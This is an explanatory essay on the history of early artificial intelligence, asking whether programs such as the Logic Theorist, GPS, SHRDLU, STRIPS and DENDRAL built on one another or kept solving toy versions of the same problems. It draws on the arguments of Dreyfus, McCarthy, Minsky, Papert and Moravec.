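# Has artificial intelligence progressed cumulatively, or kept solving small versions of the same problems?

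## The dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

Artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, has been an organised field of research since the mid-1950s. For roughly two decades its programs worked mostly on small problems, such as proofs in elementary logic, school algebra, puzzles, board games and tables of toy blocks. One of the best known is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It responded to typed English sentences by moving blocks and pyramids with a simulated arm and answering questions about what it had done. In a dialogue of July 1970, the user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, and the program built one when asked. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert reproduced the dialogue in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence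 at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970), written for the laboratory's sponsor in the US Defense Department. They warned that the program would not do as well if the operator decided to "change the subject", and that the sample dialogue used up most of its vocabulary.

Few early AI programs were ever scaled up to full-sized problems. In a survey of the field's early forecasts and histories, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Danny Hillis, who found AI in "explosive growth" when he visited the MIT laboratory as a first-year student in 1974. When Hillis joined as a graduate student a few years later, he recalled, the new methods did not seem to work on larger and more complicated problems. The dispute is about why they did not scale up. The field may have solved small versions of problems without a theory it could build on, and so kept meeting the same problems. Or it may have built on earlier work, but slowly,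 because the problems are hard or the computers were too weak.

### Small problems, and what it would mean to build on them

A toy problem is a version of a task small or simple enough for a program to solve, which researchers use as a stand-in for the full task. Minsky and Papert used the word "toy" for puzzles, games and other situations that have little connection to the rest of reality. They judged that AI was already quite advanced by human standards on these problems, but well behind a small child on anything that required understanding space, time or people's desires. "Toy" in this sense refers to a problem's isolation as much as its size, so chess is a toy problem even though it is hard.

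A micro-world is a closed artificial setting, such as SHRDLU's table, in which the programmer knows every object and every action in advance. Minsky and Papert used the term more broadly, for any model so simplified that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. They defended such models with the example of an engineer who first analyses a physical system by assuming perfectly rigid parts and no friction. The equations then give infinite resistance at one frequency, which is absurd. But the engineer recognises this as the sign of a resonance, adds damping to the model, solves it again near that frequency and gets a sensible answer. The first model was useful, though wrong, because it showed which frequency needed closer study.

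The builders of the blocks world meant it to do the same for vision and language. The MIT laboratory's *Proposal to Arpa for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* set out a plan to extend the vision programs from flat-faced blocks to electronic components, with their curves, highlights and shadows, and to move the language programs to electronics as well.

If that plan had succeeded, it would have been a clear case of cumulative progress, in which later work starts from earlier methods, theory or code and extends them to larger cases. Methods, theory and code need not accumulate together. Minsky and Papert reported that, until shortly before 1970, programmers had usually written each new program from scratch even when they borrowed its principles from earlier work. One exception they named was Patrick Winston's program for learning descriptions of block structures, which needed little modification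 to solve some of the geometric puzzles for which Thomas Evans had written a special program in 1964. The vision researcher David Marr set a stricter standard in *Artificial Intelligence* (1977), where he defined a result as a theory of a problem that, once established, "never has to be done again".

### The combinatorial explosion

When nobody knows a direct method for solving a problem, a program has to search. It tries the possible first steps, then the steps that could follow each of them, until it reaches a solution. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an early statement of the MIT group's aims, Minsky, Papert and colleagues noted that for interesting problems the space of potential solutions is "ordinarily so enormous" that plain search will not work. That space grows exponentially or faster as the problem gets larger, which is called the combinatorial explosion. If each step offers *b* options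 and the solution is *d* steps away, there are *b* to the power *d* sequences of steps to examine.

If each step offers ten options, a search six steps deep examines 10⁶ lines, or one million. A machine 1,000 times faster examines 10⁹ lines in the same time, which takes the search nine steps deep. The gain would still be three steps if the search already went fifty steps deep, because a machine *k* times faster always adds log *k* / log *b* steps, where *b* is the number of options per step. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, plotted the power per unit of cost of 150 computers and found that in the decades after 1950 it took about twenty years to rise a thousandfold. At that pace, it takes about twenty years for faster hardware to add three steps.

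A heuristic is a rule that narrows a search by steering it toward promising options, usually without guaranteeing success. For example, a heuristic might cut the options at each step from ten to five.

| Steps | Lines with 10 options | Lines with 5 options | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 million | 15,625 | 64-fold |
| 9 | 1 billion | about 2 million | 512-fold |
| 12 | 1 trillion | about 244 million | 4,096-fold |
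| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 95 trillion | about a million-fold |

The heuristic's saving doubles with every step, so on a ten-step problem it helps about as much as the thousandfold faster machine. It helps more than the machine only on longer problems. But the heuristic only postpones the explosion. Checking the 95 trillion lines in the last row at a million lines a second would still take about three years.

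A rule that saves work by discarding half the options may discard the right one. John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI project, gave an example from chess in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his review of the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). The report was a critical survey of AI that Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned. McCarthy wrote that, according to experiments, chess programs usually err because they failed to examine a line of play, and less often because they misjudged the final position. He added that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" ordinarily meant a device for reducing it.

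This arithmetic is why success on a toy problem can mislead. Minsky and Papert wrote that the typical theorem-proving program of their day did a presentable job when given a small enough body of knowledge, but ground to "an exponential stop" as its programmers relaxed the restrictions. A program's success at searching six steps doesn't show that it can search twenty. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that anyone who gets a simple system to work is already on the way to a machine with useful, general intelligence.

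Search also depends on the representation, the form in which a program receives the problem and the relevant knowledge. Evans's puzzles, for example, ask "A is to B as C is to which of these?" In one discussed by Minsky and Papert in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), a child explains that you get from A to B by moving the big circle down, and from C to the answer by moving the big triangle down. A program that stores "big circle" and "big triangle" has two different rules and must find what they share. If it stores "big figure" in both places, the rules are identical and the puzzle is nearly solved. Winston's program also benefited from a better representation. Nine blocks form 36 pairs, each with its own spatial relations to record. Once the program had learned the concept of an arch, it could describe a nine-block scene in terms of arches and leave out most of those relations.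 A good representation can shrink a problem before any search begins, but somebody has to find it, and McCarthy described "great difficulties" in his review in finding ways to represent knowledge of the world in programs.

### Three accounts of slow progress

According to the repetition account, early successes left little theory, so later researchers had to start again on the same problems. If this is right, researchers who eventually solve a problem should discard the earlier solutions to it. The old methods should also still perform poorly on modern machines, because lack of speed was never their problem. But researchers may drop an approach because they have learned that it fails, and McCarthy counted the approaches that AI had "explored and tentatively rejected" among its accomplishments. Discarded programs therefore support the repetition account only if the lessons learned from them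 were lost too.

According to the computing-power account, AI has progressed slowly mainly because affordable computers were too weak. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec estimated that the PDP-10, a common research machine of the time, was about a million times less powerful than the human visual system. He called this gap a reason for the field's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to flight, which is extremely difficult with a weak engine, though with enough power even a shingle will fly. The account predicts that simple or old methods will succeed once machines are fast enough. In a later paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that the performance of AI systems tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. But methods improved over the same decades, so this pattern cannot show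 whether the gains came from faster hardware or better methods. Researchers can separate the two by running an old method on a new machine.

According to the difficulty account, progress was slow mainly because the problems are intrinsically hard. McCarthy leaned this way in the review. He judged that AI had been only moderately successful, and that its rate of solid progress was perhaps greater than that of most social sciences and less than that of many physical sciences. He thought this was perhaps to be expected "considering the difficulty of the problem". According to a report that Muehlhauser cites, McCarthy said at a 2006 conference that the 1956 workshop that launched the field had fallen short of his hopes because "AI is harder than we thought". Slow progress alone cannot confirm the difficulty account, since the other two accounts are also meant to explain it. Unlike them, the difficulty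 account predicts that solving the problems still takes a lot of resources even where researchers have a good theory and fast machines.

### Why the accounts can be true together

A program's running time is the number of operations it performs divided by the speed of the machine, and the number of operations depends on both the problem and the method. If the solution to the earlier search, with ten options per step, lies twelve steps away and the machine examines a million lines a second, the search takes between eleven and twelve days. The heuristic that halves the options cuts this to about four minutes, while a machine 1,000 times faster, without the heuristic, cuts it to about seventeen minutes. A researcher who has only an hour of computer time and fails can truthfully say that the machine was too slow, and a colleague can just as truthfully say that the method was poor. The difficulty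 of the problem is also to blame, because the same search would have succeeded within the hour if the solution had been six steps away.

Minsky and Papert described a version of this in 1970. They contrasted a "POWER" theory, in which progress comes from faster or more parallel computers and better general search, with a "KNOWLEDGE" theory, in which it comes from better ways to express and use what people know. They favoured the knowledge theory, but called the contrast a caricature of a trade-off "that we do not yet know how to talk about productively".

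McCarthy took a similarly mixed position in his May 1976 reply to Moravec, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas of the time would guarantee human-level intelligence, even on machines a billion times more powerful, and thought existing computers could reach it if programmed well enough. But he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted. These views are consistent because an idea that would make a slow machine sufficient may be harder to find than a fast machine is to build.

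McCarthy did reject outright Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and merely impractical to run. He answered that if this were true, somebody could run one slowly. On Moravec's own figures, fully processing a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points should take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a fifth of that on a newer model of the same computer. Anyone with a brute-force solution to vision should therefore be able to demonstrate it right away. This is a good test when a slow computer would still finish in a reasonable time, but it fails for problems in which the number of possibilities explodes, because the program might have to run for millions of years.

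The balance may also differ from task to task, so a single verdict on the whole field could well be wrong about part of it. Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* considers the view that hardware is already sufficient and only conceptual problems remain. He found this plausible for reasoning but "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

### A short timeline

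The dates below are for orientation. Historians disagree about how to divide the period. Some start the first "AI winter", a collapse of funding and confidence, around 1973, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson regarded roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Muehlhauser describes both views, and his survey covers the events below from 1956 to 1984, except SHRDLU.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1954 | IBM and Georgetown University demonstrate machine translation on selected Russian sentences |
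| 1956 | A summer meeting at Dartmouth College launches AI as a field |
| 1966 | An advisory committee sees no immediate prospect of machine translation for general scientific text; the US government cancels its funding for translation projects |
| 1970 | Winograd's SHRDLU obeys commands about toy blocks |
| 1973 | The Lighthill report appears; Britain goes on to end support for AI research in all but two universities |
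| Early 1980s | Companies adopt expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to narrow decisions |
| 1984 | Senior researchers on a conference panel warn of a coming "AI winter" |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, forty years after the AI pioneer Herbert Simon forecast a computer champion within ten |
| 2012 | A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin |
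| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a conversational program built on a large neural network |
| 2026 | Large neural networks of this general kind are the field's leading systems |

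## What the early programs solved, by their authors' reports

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted a program that would find proofs roughly as people do, by trying what looks promising. They described the design of the Logic Theorist, which used heuristics similar to those they had observed in human problem-solving, in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956). With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they reported on its performance in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957).

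### Proofs by rule of thumb and by procedure

The Logic Theorist's test problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The book's early chapters deal with statements built from letters such as P and Q and the words "not", "and", "or" and "implies". The program worked backward from the theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield it in a single step. If that step depended on a statement not yet proved, the program tried to prove that statement next. To keep the search small, it tried only earlier theorems that looked similar enough to the target.

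The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory, so a faster machine or one with more memory might have avoided them. But Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that the program could not prove one of the 14 at all, and they believed the same of another.

The logician Hao Wang used a different method in the summer of 1958, on an IBM 704 computer. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) explains that his program did not need to guess which theorem to use, because it took the statement itself apart. The program kept two lists. The first held statements assumed to be true, and the second held statements of which at least one must then be true. At each step it removed the leftmost logical word by a fixed rule. The proof of theorem 2.45, "not (P or Q) implies not P", runs as follows.

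| Step | Assumed true | At least one must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not (P or Q) | not P |
| 1 | (nothing) | not P; P or Q |
| 2 | P | P or Q |
| 3 | P | P; Q |

In each of the first two steps, a statement moves to the other list and loses its "not". In the third, "P or Q" splits into its parts. P is now on both lists, so the theorem holds. Some rules split the work into two branches, but every step leaves fewer logical words, so the procedure always stops. If the statement is not a theorem, the procedure ends with a counterexample.

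Wang's program proved more than 200 theorems in about 37 minutes, all but three of them spent reading and printing. It proved the Logic Theorist's 52 theorems in less than five minutes. Theorem 2.45 took the Logic Theorist 12 minutes and Wang's program about three seconds. The Logic Theorist stopped without proving theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes, while Wang's program proved it in about six seconds.

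These times reflect a difference in computers as well as in methods, since the Logic Theorist ran on JOHNNIAC. The guarantee of an answer is better evidence of the method's advantage, because the Logic Theorist could not have found the proof it missed even on a faster machine.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had set standard procedures aside partly because one such procedure would have needed thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang answered that they had picked a particularly inefficient procedure. He granted that the comparison might seem unfair because the approaches were so different, but concluded that they had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". That is fair to the Logic Theorist as a theorem prover, but less fair given that they meant the program partly as a study of how people solve problems.

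Wang's method also came from outside AI. He borrowed it from the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen, who had worked on the structure of proofs before electronic computers existed. So theory accumulated here, and a newcomer to the problem could use it, but the first AI program for the task had not used it.

The mathematician Martin Davis points out in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011) that the only inputs to Wang's prover were the statements of the theorems. But *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that Wang spent seven hours putting 376 theorems into code before a later IBM machine proved them in nine minutes.

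One of Wang's programs generated statements and was meant to pick out the interesting theorems. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 statements and stored about 1,000 theorems. Wang called the result disappointing because his rules for recognising trivial theorems were too crude to exclude enough of them.

### A general program and its special parts

Newell, Shaw and Simon developed the Logic Theorist into the General Problem Solver (GPS), which first ran in 1957 and which they hoped would handle many kinds of task with one method. GPS compares its current state with the goal and picks out a difference between them. It then looks up the operators likely to reduce that kind of difference in a table. If the chosen operator can't yet be applied, its next subgoal is to make that operator applicable. This method became known as means-ends analysis.

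One of its problems was to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Three steps are enough. One swaps the two halves so that R comes last, another rewrites "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q", and a third swaps P and Q. A person can see the answer almost at once, but the program has to find these steps among all the operators that logic allows.

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) gives the most detailed account of how general GPS was. The program's core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing about any particular subject. It dealt only with objects, operators, differences and goals. Everything else belonged to what Newell called a task environment, and this version had two complete ones. The environment for logic took up about 2,100 words. The other took up about 900 and covered a single puzzle, in which three missionaries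 and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank.

The division was real, since the same core worked on both tasks, and reusing code is one form of cumulative progress. But Newell wrote that adding a third environment "still requires an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". The programmer had to go through some eighteen lists and routines, including the possible differences, their order of importance, the table connecting them to operators, and tests for whether two objects are the same. The logic operators were forms into which the program could substitute expressions. Boat trips did not fit this form conveniently, so the puzzle needed a special routine. Newell's example of a third task was proving identities in trigonometry, which he and his colleagues had worked through by hand "but not run yet on GPS".

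Memory also limited GPS, which soon outgrew JOHNNIAC's 4,096 words and was rewritten for IBM machines with about eight times as much. That left at most 16,000 words of working space. Each goal took 100 to 150 words, so there was room for perhaps 110 to 160 goals, even if the program stored nothing else there. When space ran short, GPS moved goals to auxiliary storage, and if that did not free enough, the run ended. A larger memory would have let GPS pursue more goals, but someone would still have had to write the next task environment.

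### From GPS to a robot

Means-ends analysis reappeared in STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. They wrote it at the Stanford Research Institute for Shakey, a wheeled robot that carried a television camera, moved around a few rooms and pushed large boxes. STRIPS represented the world as a list of logical statements, such as "box 1 is at place A". It represented each action with three more lists of what must be true beforehand, what stops being true and what becomes true.

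Suppose the goal is to have box 1 at place B. STRIPS finds that the goal does not follow from the current statements and looks for an action that would add the missing one. Pushing the box from A to B would add it, but the robot must first be next to the box, so getting there becomes the next goal. Once the plan includes the push, STRIPS deletes "box 1 is at A", adds "box 1 is at B" and leaves every other statement alone. Leaving the other statements alone matters most, because otherwise the program would have to prove after every move that the walls and the other boxes were still where they had been. This shortcut is safe as long as nothing happens that the lists leave out, such as a person walking in and moving a box.

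STRIPS checked whether a goal or condition followed from its statements by using a general theorem prover, which came from later work on mechanical proof. Fikes and Nilsson thus combined two earlier lines of research and applied them to a new problem, which suggests that the field was building on its past work.

The problems were still small. In the 1971 examples, the robot pushes three boxes together, goes to another room, and climbs on a box to turn on a light. The real Shakey had wheels and no arms, so it could have planned the last task but not carried it out. The researchers also gave it flat floors, good lighting, and large, plain objects that its camera could pick out.

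A 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which Muehlhauser examines, claimed that with the right equipment the robot Shakey could travel about the moon for months without direction from the earth. The historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Bert Raphael, who worked on the project, said that the reporter had never seen a demonstration, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit. The gap between what Shakey could do and what the magazine described is therefore poor evidence about what the researchers had claimed.

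### Analogies and blocks at MIT

Researchers at MIT worked less on general search and more on descriptions. Thomas Evans's program ANALOGY (1964) solved geometric analogy puzzles from intelligence tests. Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, give the main idea in four steps:

1. Describe figure A and figure C.
2. Change the description of A until it describes B.
3. Describe that change.
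4. Apply the same change to the description of C and see whether the result fits one of the answers much better than the others. If it does not, start again with different descriptions.

The third step describes a change between descriptions, which lets the program apply a rule about circles to triangles. Minsky and Papert reported that ANALOGY performed about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests. They added that it could handle only one kind of problem and did not improve with experience, and that its success, strictly speaking, proved nothing about how human intelligence works.

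They also answered an obvious objection that a program could describe a figure in far too many ways to try them all. They replied that anyone who tries to list these descriptions will find it hard to get beyond combinations of a few phrases such as "inside of", "left of" and "bigger than". This is convincing for test puzzles, whose designers want people to find the intended description, but it hardly applies to a photograph of a street. ANALOGY also never had to find the lines in a picture, because Evans entered each figure as a coded list of dots, lines and curves.

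By 1972 the MIT laboratory had come to think that its new subjects, blocks and children's stories, were better suited to studying intelligence than the traditional puzzles, games and theorems. The best-known result of the change was SHRDLU, which Winograd described in his 1971 thesis. SHRDLU's simulated table held five blocks, three pyramids and a box.

Early in the published dialogue the user types "Pick up a big red block." The program gets from the sentence to the action roughly as follows:

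1. Its grammar routines recognise a command, with "pick up" as the verb and "a big red block" as the object.
2. Its meaning routines turn the object into a small search program: find an X such that X is a block, X is red and X is big. Because the user wrote "a", any such X will do.
3. The search runs through a database that holds the type, colour, size and position of every object, and finds a suitable block.
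4. The verb becomes a goal. To pick up the block the hand must grasp it, and to grasp it the hand needs a clear top. The database shows a green block resting there.
5. Clearing the top becomes a goal in its turn. The program finds an empty space for the green block and plans to put it there first.
6. The finished plan uses only three basic actions, which are to move the hand, to grasp and to let go. The program carries them out on the display and prints "OK".

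When the user next asks for "the pyramid", the program replies that it does not understand which pyramid is meant, because "the" implies a single pyramid and the database contains three. Winograd's main advance was to combine grammar, meaning and knowledge of the scene in this way. Earlier language programs had mostly relied on matching patterns of words.

Winograd also built on earlier work. He took his approach to grammar from the linguist Michael Halliday, and for the chain of goals he used part of PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed at MIT. In PLANNER, a fact such as "to grasp a thing, first clear its top" is a small program that runs whenever something needs to be grasped.

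### How the problems became small

The simplest way to shrink a problem is to use few objects. The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has only 16 reachable legal arrangements, counting the position of the boat, and its shortest solution takes 11 crossings. A program that recorded where it had been could try every arrangement. Even bad heuristics succeed on such a problem, so success is weak evidence that a program's heuristics are good. SHRDLU's table allows far more arrangements, but the program still had only a handful of objects to check when it searched for "a big red block".

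A closed world also lets a program draw conclusions from what it does not find. If SHRDLU's database records nothing on top of a block, the top is clear. A robot with a camera cannot reason like this, because it may have overlooked something. STRIPS relies on the same assumption when it treats everything left out of an action's description as unchanged. Extending such a program to an ordinary room therefore takes more than a longer list of objects, because some of its inferences would no longer be valid.

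Each program's author also chose how it represented the problem. Newell decided which differences GPS would detect in a logical expression, and Winograd decided that the world consisted of objects with types, colours and positions. Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, studied how the formulation of a problem affects how efficiently a program can solve it. He thought researchers would need to understand this relationship before they could write programs that chose the best representation themselves. Until such programs existed, the person who set up the problem deserved part of the credit for any solution.

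Winograd recalled in a 1991 interview with the historian Arthur Norberg that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue very carefully, line by line, and that nobody had tried to make the program ready for other people to use. The dialogue shows that SHRDLU could handle the chosen test cases, but it gives no success rate for sentences that a stranger would type.

The theorems of *Principia* were an easy test in a way that nobody had noticed, even though Whitehead and Russell wrote them long before there were programs to prove them. Wang discovered this, to his surprise, when he went on to the chapters that add the words "all" and "some" to the logic. No procedure can decide every statement of that richer logic, but every theorem in those chapters fell within a simple part of it for which a procedure exists. His program proved 139 of the 158 theorems as it stood. He traced 12 of the failures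 to small defects in the program, and the other seven theorems needed a simple preliminary step. Wang's program deserves credit for the proofs, but the theorems were not a sample of what mathematicians find difficult.

### Two programs that fit the word "toy" badly

Arthur Samuel's checkers program played complete games under the ordinary rules. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He estimated that following every line of play to the end would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time.

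The program learned the weights by playing. It scored the position on the board directly, then scored it again by looking ahead, and treated the second score as more reliable because it took more of the game into account. If the two scores differed, the program adjusted its weights to bring the direct score closer to the other. It also replaced features that proved of little use with others from the list. Samuel reported that in eight or ten hours of play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

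Samuel's checkers program could select features but not create new ones, and he knew of no satisfactory way to make it invent them. In a second paper in 1967, he reported much stronger play, with a better method of scoring and deeper search, but wrote that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. The second program extended the first, which makes Samuel's work one of the clearest cases of cumulative progress in the period. Checkers is a toy problem only in Minsky and Papert's sense of being isolated, not in the sense of being small.

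DENDRAL addressed a substantial, real-world problem, helping chemists identify unknown compounds. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues began it at Stanford University in 1965. The program was given a compound's chemical formula and mass spectrum and had to work out how the atoms were connected. A mass spectrum records the masses of the fragments into which an instrument has broken the molecules, and the spectra DENDRAL used came from real laboratory samples.

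The program worked in three stages. First, it used rules about how molecules break to decide which groups of atoms had to be present and which could not be. It then generated every structure that met these conditions, without repeats. Finally, it predicted a spectrum for each structure and ranked the structures by how well the prediction matched the real spectrum.

The Stanford group worked on a problem that chemists actually had, and used chemical knowledge to narrow down the huge number of possible structures for amines, a family of compounds that contain nitrogen. For one amine with 20 carbon atoms, the mass spectrum reduced the possible structures from 14,715,813 to 1,284,792, and a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, left only one.

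But the chemists had to supply that knowledge for one family of compounds at a time. The early program dealt mainly with simple families such as ethers, alcohols and amines, and its rules for amines could not be used for other tasks, such as planning a route or reading a sentence. DENDRAL is evidence against the claim that early AI solved only small versions of problems. It does not show that the field had found a general way to move from small problems to full-sized ones, because its developers had reached a full-sized problem by choosing a narrow one and adding a great deal of expert knowledge. The builders of expert systems later did the same in other fields.

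The table sets these programs beside four others from the same period. Dates are those of the first main report.

| Program | Task | Size of its world | What people removed or supplied | Reported result or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown–IBM demonstration (1954) | Translate Russian into English | 250 words, six grammar rules | The sentences, chosen in advance | Translated more than 60 sentences |
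| Logic Theorist (1956) | Prove theorems in logic | First 52 theorems of *Principia* | Axioms, heuristics, order of theorems | 38 proved; at least one beyond its method |
| Geometry prover, Herbert Gelernter (1959) | Prove theorems in school geometry | Points, lines and angles in one figure | A diagram for each problem | Used the diagram to reject false subgoals |
| GPS (1959) | General problem-solving | Two complete task environments in the 1963 version | Differences, operators and the table linking them | A new task needed expert programming |
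| Checkers program, Samuel (1959) | Play checkers | The full game | 38 features for scoring positions | Beat its author; in 1967 still behind the masters |
| Wang's provers (1960) | Prove theorems in logic | More than 350 theorems of *Principia* | Rules from earlier logicians; theorems coded by hand | All of the simpler logic; 139 of 158 in the richer one |
| SAINT, James Slagle (1961) | Solve integrals | First-year university calculus | Standard forms and transformations | Solved most of its test problems |
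| ANALOGY (1964) | Solve geometric analogies | A few simple figures per puzzle | Figures coded as dots, lines and curves | Level of fifteen-year-olds; one kind of puzzle |
| STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow (1964) | Solve algebra problems stated in words | A restricted form of English | Sentence patterns and some general facts | Solved school problems that fitted the patterns |
| DENDRAL (from 1965) | Infer chemical structures | Millions of candidates for some compounds | Chemists' rules for each family | Worked on real spectra, within those families |
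| STRIPS on Shakey (1971) | Plan a robot's actions | A few rooms and boxes | Conditions and effects of every action | Planned short sequences in a prepared setting |
| SHRDLU (1971) | Obey and answer typed English | Eight toy objects and a box | All facts about the scene; no camera or real arm | Held a long dialogue about this one subject |

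## Witnesses who said the field kept starting again

By the mid-1970s, several people who knew these programs well had concluded that later researchers could not build on most of them. They disagreed about the reason. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that success in a small, closed setting was not a step toward coping with ordinary life. John McCarthy at Stanford and Drew McDermott at MIT, both AI researchers, blamed how their colleagues described their own work. David Marr thought that most projects had never worked out what problem they were solving. Better reports would help if McCarthy and McDermott were right, but would make little difference if Dreyfus was.

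### Dreyfus and the first step

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reported a "recurrent pattern" in the field, in which an early, dramatic success gave way to unexpected difficulties.

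Dreyfus's clearest case was machine translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research without getting high-quality translations. Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, as saying that the early researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few left were very hard. Chess followed a similar course. A Los Alamos program played a weak but legal game on a six-by-six board in 1956. Dreyfus wrote that nine years later the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on the full eight-by-eight board.

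But Samuel's checkers program, which Dreyfus also described, kept improving, and the stall in chess was temporary. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. An approach that has reached its limit can look just like one that is improving slowly for a decade or so.

Dreyfus thought he could tell the two apart because he had an explanation for the difficulties. He argued that people are dimly aware of much more than they attend to, can tell what is essential from what is accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, and that nobody could program a digital computer to do the same. Seymour Papert wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, to show that Dreyfus's errors were "not occasional". Papert thought Dreyfus's account of why machines could play checkers but not chess was completely muddled. Some people had told Papert that replying was a waste of time, because attempts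 to translate Russian by computer really had run into difficulties. They had a point, since Dreyfus could be right about the difficulties even if he was wrong about their cause.

In 1972, Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* that AI had been stagnating since its exciting start. Bruce Buchanan, one of DENDRAL's developers, objected that the book left out the most recent five years of research, including new work on language. Dreyfus replied with his main argument against micro-worlds in a 1979 introduction, which he reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992).

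Dreyfus took an example from Minsky and Papert in which a child called Janet tells another child that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. Minsky and Papert listed what a program would need to know to follow this, including time, people, giving, bargaining, stealing, pretending, anger, and how the value of food compares with the value of toys. They admitted that such a list seems endless at first, but insisted that it is "only large" and that new concepts become harder to find after a while. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe this. He wrote that physicists can start with a simple, isolated system and gradually add complications because everything they study presumably follows from lawlike relations among the same basic elements. Nobody had shown that everyday understanding has such elements.

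Dreyfus took a test case from SHRDLU's dialogue. The user types that he owns the blocks that are not red, but nothing that supports a pyramid. He then asks whether he owns the box, and the program correctly answers no. Herbert Simon pointed out that SHRDLU only checks whether an object carries the tag "owned". He thought the program would understand owning a box if it could, for example, recall how it had acquired the box, look for a receipt, and treat a request to move its own box differently from a request to move someone else's. Dreyfus replied that even this would not be enough, because owning makes sense only in a community that has the practice of owning things. Simon thought a programmer could add the missing abilities one by one, but Dreyfus thought each of them depended on the rest of human life.

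Dreyfus concluded that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world. He used "world" to mean a body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives people's activities their meaning. Business and the theatre qualify because each presupposes the everyday world, but a table of blocks does not qualify, so he saw "no way" to combine and extend micro-worlds into everyday life.

The argument cannot prove that, because how far a program can be extended depends on the program, not on a definition of "world". Dreyfus acknowledged in 1992 that nobody had proved this kind of AI impossible. His factual claim that the extensions had failed has better support, because he could quote the MIT laboratory's own funding proposals. In the proposal for 1973, Minsky and Papert reported that several people had added to SHRDLU but had not got very far. In a proposal two years later, the laboratory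 admitted that extending such abilities to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward". But in 1973 Minsky and Papert had a more ordinary explanation, that the original program was complicated in its details. People cannot extend a program if they cannot follow its code, however "world" is defined.

By 1992 Dreyfus was recommending neural networks as an alternative, because they learn from examples and don't need a programmer to write down rules for everyday life. That judgement has held up well, since large neural networks are the field's leading systems in 2026. In 1965 he had forecast that significant progress in two of the four kinds of intelligent activity he distinguished would have to wait for computers of "an entirely different sort". This forecast has held up less well, because today's networks run on digital computers.

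### Reports that left little to build on

In his 1974 review of the Lighthill report, after defending the field against Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that much work in AI suffered from "the 'look ma, no hands' disease". Someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper saying so. The paper doesn't identify the mechanism responsible, and often doesn't explain coherently how the program works. His example was a newsletter that printed the scores of a computer chess tournament as if the players were human. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move in a position, what class of positions it belonged to, and how a later program might recognise that class. Without such an analysis, the next programmer learns that something is possible but has to work out how from the beginning.

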